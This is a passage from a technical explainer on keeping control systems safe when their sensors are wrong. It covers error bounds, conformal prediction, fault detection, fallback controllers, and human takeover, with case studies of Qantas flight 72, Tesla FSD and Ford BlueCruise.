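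Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the rule only in simulation. In one test, a robot had to stay in a corridor that extended 1 unit to either side of the middle while following a path that lay partly outside it. The sensor error always made the robot appear closer to the middle than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed at an error of 0.1. The new rule kept the robot inside for errors up to a larger threshold, which depended on γ₁ and γ₂. With both set to 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle and did not follow its path at all.

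Raising the constants also stops helping at some point. Large values make the command change sharply with the estimated state, so a small sensor error causes a large command error, much as with a high feedback gain. The threshold for staying in the original safe set then falls back.

### Where does the error bound come from?

For a simple sensor, ε may come from a data sheet or a comparison with a better instrument. A neural network that turns images into positions has no data sheet, and its error varies from place to place.

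Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derived a bound from the training data. Suppose the network is wrong by at most *R* at the positions where it was trained, and its error grows by at most *S* for every centimetre the robot moves away from them. If the robot's planned path runs through those positions, then ε in the contraction bound becomes *R* + *S* · *D*, which gives

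*D*(*t*+1) ≤ (ρ + *LS*) · *D*(*t*) + *LR*

If the robot with ρ = 0.9 and *L* = 0.5 has *R* = 2 centimetres and *S* = 0.1, the limit on the deviation doubles from 10 to 20 centimetres. At *S* = 0.2, the factor in front of *D* reaches 1 and there is no limit, because each centimetre of deviation adds enough new error to cancel the loop's correction.

The frozen thermometer is an extreme case of this. Its error grows by one degree for every degree the room warms, so *S* is 1. With a controller that closes half the gap, ρ and *L* are both 0.5 and the factor is again 1, which is why the room warmed by 1.5 degrees at every step.

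The researchers therefore designed controllers that keep the robot close to the positions in its training data. They tested them in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a vehicle that moved like a point mass and estimated its position from dashboard images. They needed about 30,000 training points for the neural network. The robust controllers kept the vehicle near the training data, whereas two standard designs let it drift away until the position estimates failed.

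The derivation assumes that the robot's state determines the image. If somebody knocks the camera, the same position produces a different image, and the error may exceed *R* even at positions where the network was trained. The bound therefore covers imperfect learning, but not a camera that moves after training.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A control loop can fail even when the sensor's average error, the measure machine learning researchers usually report, is essentially zero. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example in which deviations grow unless the controller corrects them. The sensor is perfect within a certain range, except at one exact position where it reads zero. Outside that range it always reads zero.

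The target path passes through the bad position, where the controller receives a reading of zero and gives the wrong command. This takes the system to the edge of the range. From then on the sensor keeps reading zero, so the controller makes no correction and the deviation grows without limit. Testing at random positions would almost certainly miss the single bad one.

A safety proof therefore needs a limit on the error at every position the system might visit. Establishing that limit takes far more data than achieving a low average error. Placing a training point every 10 centimetres takes about 10 points along a 1-metre line and 100 over a square metre. Covering six dimensions, such as position and orientation in space, at a similar density takes a million.

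Dean and Recht proved a limit on how much worse a loop with learned perception can perform than one with perfect perception. Halving that limit requires 64 times as much data with two measured dimensions and 1,024 times as much with six. The method is realistic for a vehicle's position on a road, but hardly for a robot arm among many movable objects.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that needs much less data because it allows the bound to fail in a chosen share of cases. It works without any assumption about how the errors are distributed. To get a bound that holds with 90% probability, an engineer could proceed as follows:

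1. Run the robot 19 times under the conditions in which it will work, with a more accurate instrument alongside.
2. Write down the largest sensor error of each run.
3. Sort the 19 numbers from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 0.9 by the number of runs plus one, round up if necessary, and take the number at that place in the list. Here that is 0.9 × 20, so the 18th.

If the two largest errors are 2.4 and 3.1 centimetres, the bound is 2.4 centimetres. The next run will bring the total to 20, and its error is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18 in 20, or 90%. With the robot's ρ and *L* from before, an error of at most 2.4 centimetres keeps the deviation within 12 centimetres, so this limit also holds with at least 90% probability.

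Higher confidence requires more data. A 90% bound takes at least 9 runs, and a 99.9% bound takes at least 999. Even at 99.9%, one run in a thousand may exceed the bound, and the method does not limit by how much. A delivery company whose robots make a thousand trips a day would have to expect about one such trip daily.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a bound that covers less than 90% of future runs. A stricter version of the method uses a larger number from the list. With 200 runs, it takes the 198th number instead of the 181st, and the bound then covers at least 90% of future runs with 95% confidence.

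### When a new controller invalidates the bound

The calculation assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones. A new controller can break this assumption, even if the sensor has not changed. Suppose the robot made its 19 runs down the middle of a warehouse aisle. The designers then give it a controller based on the margin they derived from those runs, which keeps it 12 centimetres away from the shelves and makes it take wider bends. In those bends, which the old data did not cover, the camera views the shelf edges at a slant and its error reaches 5 centimetres.

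Dean and colleagues warned in 2019 that data collected with one controller may not describe the errors under another. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, showed how severe the consequences can be. They studied errors in the controller's model of how the system responds to commands, so their results apply to sensors only by analogy. But the circular problem is the same, because the bound shapes the controller and the controller affects the errors.

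In their example, a system has to keep its state *x* above zero, but the controller's model has the direction of the response wrong, as with swapped wires. The first controller has no safety margin and always gives the command −0.3. The model expects this to lower *x*, but it raises *x*, so every run is safe by accident. From these runs, the researchers calculate a 90% bound of about 1.3 on the model error and build it into a barrier function as a safety margin. The new controller gives positive commands to keep *x* well above zero, but these lower *x*. In every run, the system leaves the safe set and the model error exceeds the bound.

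Collecting new data after each change does not fully solve the problem, because each bound then describes the previous controller. The researchers' solution is to change the controller in small steps and to allow for the effect of each step:

1. Run the current controller, which uses the margin *r*, and calculate the conformal bound *q* from its errors.
2. Work out how much the errors could grow if the margin changes. The researchers prove a limit of the form κ times the size of the change, where κ depends on how strongly the system and the controller react.
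3. Choose as the new margin the smallest number that is at least *q* plus this allowance.
4. Repeat with the new controller.

If the current margin is 10, the measured bound is 6 and κ is 0.3, the new margin is about 6.9. This is the measured bound plus 0.9, which is about how much the change of 3.1 in the margin could raise the errors. A margin of 6 would leave no room for that increase.

In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, the researchers compared three ways of setting the margin, aiming for a bound that holds in 90% of runs. A bound calculated once from the first controller held in only 66.8% of runs. Recalculating it after each change, without an allowance, raised this to 87.2%, and the new method reached 99.8%. The robot never hit an obstacle under any of the three methods, so the better bound prevented no collisions in this test. On a second task, balancing a pendulum, the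 bound calculated once also worked well.

The method depends on κ, which may be hard to keep small. The researchers prove that the margin stabilizes if κ is below one third, but their formula for κ grows exponentially with the length of the run. For long runs, they suggest estimating κ from data, which could introduce another error. The first controller also has to run before there is any valid bound, so somebody must make sure that those early runs cannot hurt anyone.

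### When the sensor is outside the bound

All these proofs assume a limit on the sensor's error, and a miscalibrated sensor may exceed it. If a knock puts the robot's camera 5 centimetres off, the robot can end up 25 centimetres from its path, even though the proof is correct for errors of up to 2 centimetres.

A larger ε covers more faults but restricts the robot more. With a bound of 5 centimetres, the robot needs 25 centimetres of free space on each side, so it can no longer use narrow aisles. With a barrier function, a large enough ε leaves no permitted command.

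Another weakness of conformal bounds is that they can hold for a whole fleet while failing for the robots with miscalibrated sensors. Suppose one robot in twenty has a badly mounted camera. A 90% bound allows one trip in ten to exceed it, so it can hold for the fleet even if every trip by those robots exceeds it. If the cameras shift after the engineers have collected their data, the 90% guarantee is no longer valid.

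One reply is that a stated bound gives people something definite to check, which a success rate of 93% does not. A technician can place a target at a known distance and see whether the camera is right to within 2 centimetres. A test team can deliberately add errors of 2 centimetres, and if the robot strays more than 10 centimetres, ρ or *L* must be wrong. The system can also check the bound as it runs, for instance by comparing the readings of two cameras, which cannot differ by more than 4 centimetres if each is right to within 2.

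This reply is partly convincing, because an assumption that people can test is safer than one that nobody has written down. But checks can miss violations of the assumption. A camera that passes in the morning may get knocked out of position at noon, and two cameras on the same bent bracket can agree while both are wrong.

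## Can the system detect that its sensor is wrong, and what should it do then?

A system can check a sensor only against something else, such as a second sensor or a model that predicts the next reading. The difference between the reading and the expected value is the *residual*. Noise scatters an accurate sensor's residuals around zero, but an offset shifts their average, so a monitor can raise an alarm when the average is too far from zero.

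Averaging takes time. If independent residuals have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of *n* of them has a standard error of σ/√*n*. For an offset β to stand out by three standard errors, the monitor needs

*n* = 9 · (σ/β)²

readings. This comes to 36 readings for an offset of half the noise level and 900 for a tenth of it. The controller acts on every one of those readings before the alarm. At ten commands per second, each clipped to 1 centimetre, a robot arm could move 36 centimetres during the first 36 readings.

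Even then, an alarm set at three standard errors has only a 50% chance of going off, because the remaining noise is as likely to lower the average as to raise it. Raising the chance to 98% takes about 100 readings. A lower threshold would detect the fault sooner but cause more false alarms, which are already common at three standard errors. An accurate sensor exceeds that threshold in about one test in 370, so a monitor that tests once per second raises a false alarm roughly every six minutes.

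Small offsets take the longest to detect. This matters little for a thermometer, whose error stays small, but when the system adds up a sensor's readings, the error grows until the offset is found. Suppose a gyroscope's residuals scatter by 0.1 degrees per second and arrive ten times a second. The test detects an offset of 0.1 degrees per second after 0.9 seconds, when the calculated heading is wrong by 0.09 degrees. It takes 90 seconds to detect an offset of 0.01 degrees per second, and by then the heading is wrong by 0.9 degrees, ten times as much.

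### Offsets that no test can find

Some offsets leave no trace in the residuals at all. In the heated room, the temperature follows *x*(*t*+1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), and the thermometer reads *y* = *x* + β. Putting these together gives

*y*(*t*+1) = *a* · *y*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + (1 − *a*) · β

A monitor that treats the thermometer as accurate predicts only the first two terms, so the residual is (1 − *a*) · β. With *a* = 0.9 and a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low, each reading is 0.3 degrees lower than predicted, because the room is warmer than the thermometer shows and loses more heat than the monitor predicts.

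If *a* = 1, the residual is zero whatever the offset. For example, a command to move a cart 1 metre along a level floor has the same effect wherever the cart starts. A cart at 5 metres with an accurate sensor produces the same readings as a cart at 4 metres whose sensor reads 1 metre too far, so no algorithm can tell them apart from the readings and commands, however much data it has. To detect the offset, the cart needs an outside reference, such as a marker at a known position.

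A sudden offset is easier to catch than slow drift, which produces no jump in the residual. If somebody knocks the cart's sensor, one residual equals the full offset and the next is back to zero, so a monitor must detect the offset from that single residual.

Even when *a* differs from 1, a residual may have several explanations. A draught that cools the room by 0.3 degrees per step makes each reading 0.3 degrees lower than predicted, exactly as the faulty thermometer does.

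### Two sensors, three sensors and shared causes

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which is wrong, so the redesigned MCAS switches itself off when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. With three sensors, the system can take the median. If two of them are accurate to within ε, so is the median, whatever the third reads. The median therefore gives the error bound that safety proofs need, as long as only one sensor fails. A mean protects less well, since an error of 21 degrees in one of three sensors shifts it by 7 degrees.

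Redundant sensors give less protection when a shared cause can make them fail together. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two sensors fail together on about one flight in 33 million. If a shared cause, such as the same wrong repair, also makes two sensors fail on one flight in a million, double failures become more than 30 times as likely. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Incorrect maintenance had let water into its angle-of-attack sensors, where it froze during the flight.

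Sensors that work on different principles, such as a camera and a radar, share fewer causes of error. A fault can still affect both if they share a bracket, a power supply or the software that combines their readings.

### Qantas flight 72

Seven weeks before the A320 crash, false data from a single unit got past the checks on another Airbus. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

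The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors and three data units that passed on their readings. One unit began sending short spikes of false values, probably because it attached one quantity's label to another's value. It marked the false angles as valid. The flight control computers therefore received wrong angles even though the sensor was not miscalibrated.

For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three values. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore averaged the left sensor and one of the right ones, and protected this average in three ways:

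1. They compared all three angles 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the median for more than one second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as one of the two averaged angles differed too much from the median, they went back to the last good average and used it for 1.2 seconds.
3. They limited how fast the average could change, except for the first value after those 1.2 seconds, which they accepted without this limit or a new comparison with the median.

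A single short spike had no effect, but the computers accepted a second spike if it was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. On flight 72, the false angle was 50.6 degrees and the correct one 2.3, so the average jumped to about 26 degrees and the computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall. The limit on the rate of change, meant to block sudden false values, then slowed the return to the correct one. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

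Taking the median would have excluded the spikes, since the other two units worked normally. Airbus had protected the system against a shared error on the right side, but in a way that exposed it to spikes from a single unit.

A larger error would have done less harm, because if the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have rejected it as implausible and switched to a simpler mode. That would have disabled one of the two functions that pushed the nose down, the one that contributed 4 of the 10 degrees of elevator movement.

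Each computer also ran its calculations in two separate channels and compared the results. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but from the same specification, so both accepted the second spike.

The maker of the data unit had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure, and Airbus had not fully considered their effects. Such spikes were also extremely rare, and the ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had caused a nose-down command. The same data unit had produced spikes on a flight in 2006 without affecting the flight path. It worked normally again after being switched off and on, so a ground test could easily have found nothing wrong.

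The design was safer near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the measured angle had been too high for two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a unit that stayed wrong for more than one second. Designers of other systems can also make a dangerous action wait longer than the fault test takes. The drawback is that the protection also comes two seconds late in a real stall.

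### Learned monitors

Residual tests need a prediction of the next reading, and no simple formula predicts the next camera image. Some learned monitors instead measure how familiar a situation is. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for vision-language-action models. The monitor uses the model's internal signals and the arm's reported position to estimate the probability that the current attempt will succeed.

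The researchers assign a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment of the successful demonstrations and train a small network to predict the list from the situation. Since the lists are random, the network's best prediction for a situation that occurs *n* times is the average of its *n* lists. The entries of that average have a mean square of about 1/*n*, so a situation seen 100 times scores about 0.01 and one seen once scores 1. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a failure after the arm has lifted.

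A second, simpler model converts these scores into a probability of success. The researchers fit it to a small set of attempts they had labelled as successes or failures. When the estimated probability was low, they let an expert take over, and the robot completed more tasks than it did without help. That comparison alone doesn't show that the monitor triggered help at the right moments, because expert help at random moments would probably raise the success rate too.

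Familiarity is only indirect evidence of whether a sensor is correct. A twisted camera produces unfamiliar images, so the monitor could react at once. If a fault rotates the arm's commands, the monitor can react only after the arm has strayed. A sensor frozen at a normal value might never look unfamiliar. The estimated probability is also reliable only if future attempts resemble the labelled ones, a weakness it shares with conformal bounds.

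Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that in March 2026 the US road safety regulator NHTSA stepped up an investigation into whether Tesla's software detects when glare or dust degrades its cameras' view.

### Recalibrating while the loop runs

A system that notices an error may be able to correct it by re-estimating how its readings relate to the state. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, tested this in simulation. Their controller had to make one quantity follow a wave between −1 and 1 and hold a second at zero, while keeping both between −3 and 3.

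The sensors began to drift after 300 steps. The first quantity's reading gradually became 35% too high and the second's 25% too high, and a tenth of each quantity leaked into the other's reading. The drift was about two thirds complete 80 steps after it began.

The controller calculates its *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that its model assigned to the latest reading. When a reading is surprising, the controller adjusts its model, including the part that links readings to the state, but only by a limited amount per step. It also widens its safety margins in proportion to the surprise.

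Nuchkrua and Boonto compared this adaptive controller with two that had fixed models. The standard one kept missing the wave after the drift. The other used a fixed safety margin and stayed within the limits, but it could not correct the sensor error. The adaptive controller returned to following the wave accurately. When the researchers removed either the limit on adaptation or the widening margins, it tracked less well or exceeded its limits.

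These results appear as graphs, without numbers for the size of the errors. The test is better evidence about tracking than about safety, because the wave stayed far from the limits.

In other scenarios, they changed the system's dynamics and left the sensors alone. They never changed both at once, and they do not report whether the controller ever blamed the wrong one. In practice this is a serious risk. If a sensor reads 35% too high in a loop with a single state, the readings follow

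*y*(*t*+1) = *a* · *y*(*t*) + 1.35 · *u*(*t*)

A sensor that reads 35% too high gives exactly the same readings as an accurate sensor with an actuator that is 35% too strong. If the sensor is at fault but the controller corrects for the actuator, it brings the reading to the target and leaves the true state 26% below it. If the actuator is at fault but the controller corrects for the sensor, the true state ends up 35% above the target.

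The draught and the faulty thermometer pose the same problem. If the room has a draught but the controller decides that its thermometer reads 3 °C low, it holds the reading at 17 °C. The thermometer is accurate, so the room is also at 17 °C instead of the intended 20 °C. Integral action would have kept the room at 20 °C without the correction, so trying to repair an accurate sensor created the offset that the repair was meant to remove.

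A system can misinterpret its sensor readings and still appear to be working correctly. Surprise, a measure of how unexpected the readings are under the system's model, falls once the model fits them, whether or not its explanation is right. Safety margins that depend on surprise then shrink while the state estimate is still wrong.

A system can detect that its sensor is wrong by checking it against an independent reference. A robot's position is known when it touches its charging station, so its position estimate can be checked then. A second thermometer can show whether an odd reading comes from a draught or a sensor offset. Between such checks, a designer can limit how far the software may change the calibration, just as they might limit an actuator's total movement. This would bound the damage from a wrong adjustment, though it would also block some correct ones.

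### What to do after an alarm

The mildest response is to widen the safety margins, so that the system continues its task but assumes a larger sensor error. If the alarm comes while a robot is already in a narrow aisle, the new margin may not fit, and the robot then has to back out using the suspect sensor.

*Dropping the suspect sensor* requires knowing which one is wrong. If two thermometers differ by 6 degrees and one is right, averaging them gives an error of 3 degrees, and picking one at random gives an error of either zero or 6. The remaining sensors must also be good enough for the task. In Fei and colleagues' tests, the wrist cameras only partly made up for the loss of the fixed camera.

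The system can switch to a simpler controller. The best-known arrangement for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, which today might be a neural network, normally runs the system, while a simple controller, whose behaviour engineers can verify, stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller early enough for it to keep the system safe.

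The warehouse robot's simple controller could just apply the brakes. At its top speed of 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to stop, including its margin. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot covers another 0.12 metres between checks, so the module must switch to braking when less than 1.07 metres is left. If the range sensor may read 0.3 metres too far, the module must switch when the reading falls below 1.37 metres.

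The Simplex arrangement protects against any mistake by the neural network, but not against a range sensor that reads 0.5 metres too far, because the decision module uses the same reading and switches too late. It helps with a miscalibrated sensor only if the decision module has another way to detect the fault, such as a second range sensor or a bumper switch.

### Which sensors does the fallback need?

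| System | Fallback | What it still needs to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Brake to a halt | Nothing, if the brakes close when the power is cut |
| Robot arm | Lock the joints | Nothing, but a locked arm may go on pressing against a person |
| Drone | Hover, then land | Its rotation and its height |
| Car | Stop in its lane | The position of the lane and the traffic behind |
| Car | Pull over to the hard shoulder | The above, plus the traffic and free space to the side |

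The fallbacks that need no sensors work only for machines that are safe when they stop moving. A Segway that cuts its motors falls over, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Such systems need some accurate readings until they have stopped safely, so their designers have to include sensors that the original fault is unlikely to affect.

A fallback may also need to behave differently depending on which fault triggered it. If a drone switches to its simple controller because its height sensor has failed, a landing routine that uses the same sensor may cut the motors several metres above the ground. Descending slowly until a contact switch closes would avoid this, but the drone might land on something fragile.

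### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping in traffic can be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in the United States, each involving a 2020 Tesla Model 3 that had stopped in a live motorway lane at night. On 6 October 2025, a lorry hit one of the cars on Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, a pickup truck hit the other from behind in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died.

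FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reports that, soon after the crash, Florida police said the Tesla had been stationary in the centre lane as the two lorries approached, but they did not know why. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, from the electric vehicle news site Electrek, links the crash to a report that Tesla filed with NHTSA. The match is based on the place, the time, the car model and the fatal outcome. In the filing, Tesla confirmed that a driver assistance system was engaged and gave the car's speed before the crash as 0 mph. It withheld its description of the crash and the software version as confidential business information.

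Nobody outside Tesla can therefore say whether a sensor error contributed. The car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or, as Electrek acknowledges, the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. The cause of the Arizona stop is also unknown. The two cases are evidence that a stationary car in a fast lane is in great danger, but not that a fallback stopped either car there.

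A lorry at 65 mph travels about 44 metres in the 1.5 seconds its driver might take to react. If it then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 84 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to recognise from almost 130 metres away, in the dark, that the car ahead is standing still.

How sensitive a monitor should be depends partly on how much harm its false alarms do. Suppose a car's sensor develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours of driving, and its monitor catches every such fault but also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Ten of every eleven alarms are false. If the car stops in its lane at every alarm, it makes eleven dangerous stops to deal with one real fault. That is worthwhile only if driving on with the fault is more than eleven times as dangerous as stopping. A needless stop by a warehouse robot only delays work by a few seconds, so its monitor can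 be far more sensitive.

A car can instead respond in steps. After a weak alarm, it could slow down moderately and leave more distance to the car ahead, which gives the monitor time to collect more readings. If the evidence grows, the car could move to the hard shoulder, and stop in its lane only if it can no longer steer safely. These steps work for a slow drift, but a camera that suddenly shifts by several degrees may leave the car no time for the first two.

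## Can a human supervisor catch what the system misses?

Many automated systems rely on a person to step in when their own checks fail. A driver who supervises a car, or a worker beside a robot arm, can prevent the harm only if several steps succeed one after another. The fault has to produce a sign that a person can perceive. The person has to notice the sign, understand it and take over, and the correction then needs time to work. Oversight succeeds if

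*t*(sign) + *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(take over) + *t*(correct) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(harm) is the time from the start of the fault until the system leaves its safe set.

The occupant of the heated room with the stuck thermometer has plenty of time to feel the heat and open a window, but a car on a motorway may hit something within seconds.

### How far does a car travel during a takeover?

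Researchers measure takeover time by putting people in an automated car, usually a simulated one, and recording how long they take to steer or brake after an alert or a sudden hazard. Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer when they were holding a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

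A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 81 metres if the driver takes 2.7 seconds to start braking. Stopping then takes another 56 metres, even with hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 100 metres away, the driver starts braking with 19 metres left and hits it at about 24 metres per second. A driver who is already watching the road and brakes within one second stops within 86 metres.

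A safety limit can't be based on the average, because many drivers are slower. Someone who needs 5 seconds travels 150 metres before braking. Hurrying drivers can also make them respond less well. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave 32 people in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. With the shorter warning, people reacted sooner, but their manoeuvres were generally worse.

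Without an alert, the driver has to work out from the car's behaviour that something is wrong, and a car that has missed an obstacle behaves normally at first. If the software usually brakes gently for a stationary car, slowing by 3 metres per second each second, then stopping from 30 metres per second takes 150 metres. The driver therefore sees nothing unusual until the obstacle is less than 150 metres away, and has to start braking hard at least 56 metres from it. That leaves 94 metres, or about 3.1 seconds, to see that the car isn't slowing, decide that it isn't going to, and brake. Even in clear weather, this is less than half a second longer than the average takeover time.

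A fault that causes an unwanted movement, such as MCAS turning the stabiliser, at least gives the person something to notice.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into how FSD performs when its cameras have poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

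By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death, according to a second NHTSA summary under the same title. FSD has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. As part of that change, Tesla added software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this "degradation detection system" did not recognise the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

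In these cases, the system gave no sign of trouble until almost all the available time had passed. The drivers could presumably see the glare or fog, but to know that the car needed help, they also had to know that its cameras could not handle those conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, says the drivers "may have been unaware" of this limitation or of their own duty to intervene.

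Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it sent NHTSA its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it might have affected the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

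On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency said the available data raise concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it planned to examine six more recent incidents. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the agency has to complete this step before it can seek a recall.

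NHTSA has not determined that the cars have a defect. Its July letter uses the term "alleged defect" for the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, most of which have presumably never had such a crash.

The nine crashes also don't measure how often supervision works, because a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash report. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

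The July letter asks Tesla for several of the intervals in the chain. For each kind of poor visibility that FSD can recognise and that makes it hand over control, NHTSA wants to know the time

- from the moment the obscured view begins until the system recognises it,
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage,
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert, and
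- from the alert until the system disengages.

For every crash, the agency also asks how long before impact the last visibility alert came and how fast the car was going. It could use these numbers to check whether a driver with an ordinary takeover time had enough time to respond. If FSD disengaged two seconds after an alert, for example, the average person in the meta-analysis would not yet have taken over.

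The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that has little reason to take over when fog appears.

The agency also asked for the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of November 2026, no reply, recall or end to the investigation had been made public.

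A driver supervising the system can see glare and fog. But if a camera has slipped on its bracket and points two degrees too far left, the driver gets no sign of it until the car starts to behave oddly.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, as long as they keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines two night-time crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. In each, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph. The crashes killed three people, all in the stationary cars. Neither the Mach-Es nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

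The board explained the drivers' failure to act separately from the cars', and named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. Both drivers relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio driver was also distracted, probably by the navigation system. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone, and was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

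The cars' own inaction was largely by design. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because signs and bridges can look like stationary vehicles to the sensors, and braking hard for a bridge could cause a crash from behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without that speed limit, but it acts only when radar and camera data together indicate an obstacle with high confidence. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence under conditions like these.

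The board listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. Ford told CNN that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Both statements can be true, since sensors that work as built can still miss a parked car. The crashes are therefore evidence about supervision and the limits of working sensors, but not about how often sensors go out of calibration.

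The owner's manual did not mention that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, so even a careful driver might have waited for the car to brake.

BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and alerts a driver who looks away from the road for more than 5 seconds continuously. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car covers about 167 metres in that time. NTSB found that even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If a half-second glance was enough, a driver could look away for 4.5 seconds out of every 5, or 90% of the time, and never receive an alert. The camera in the Philadelphia car also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring system add up short distractions over a longer period and recognise when a driver is looking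 at an object in the line of sight.

### Why people stop watching

Psychologists call the tendency to monitor a reliable machine too little *automation complacency*. In a classic experiment, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 24 people did two tasks by hand while an automatic system watched simulated engine gauges. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its misses when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges noticed nearly all the misses, so the other tasks were part of the reason people in the first experiment overlooked them.

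A driver who is watching the road may still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. At the end, the car drove towards a stationary car or a large bag and did not avoid it. Although reminders had kept the drivers attentive and they had been told about the system's limits, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking straight at the object. They had noticed it but apparently expected the car to avoid it. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze cannot detect this problem.

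A better system could cause more accidents if it makes its supervisors complacent. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes over some distance and its drivers miss 20% of them, which leads to 20 accidents. An update halves the mistakes to 50, but the drivers relax and miss half of them, so accidents rise to 25.

A large enough improvement outweighs this effect. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that the version released in November 2026 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. If dangerous mistakes fell by a factor of 25, accidents could rise only if drivers had previously missed fewer than 4% of those mistakes. But Tesla has not explained how it defines a critical intervention or what the factor of 25 refers to.

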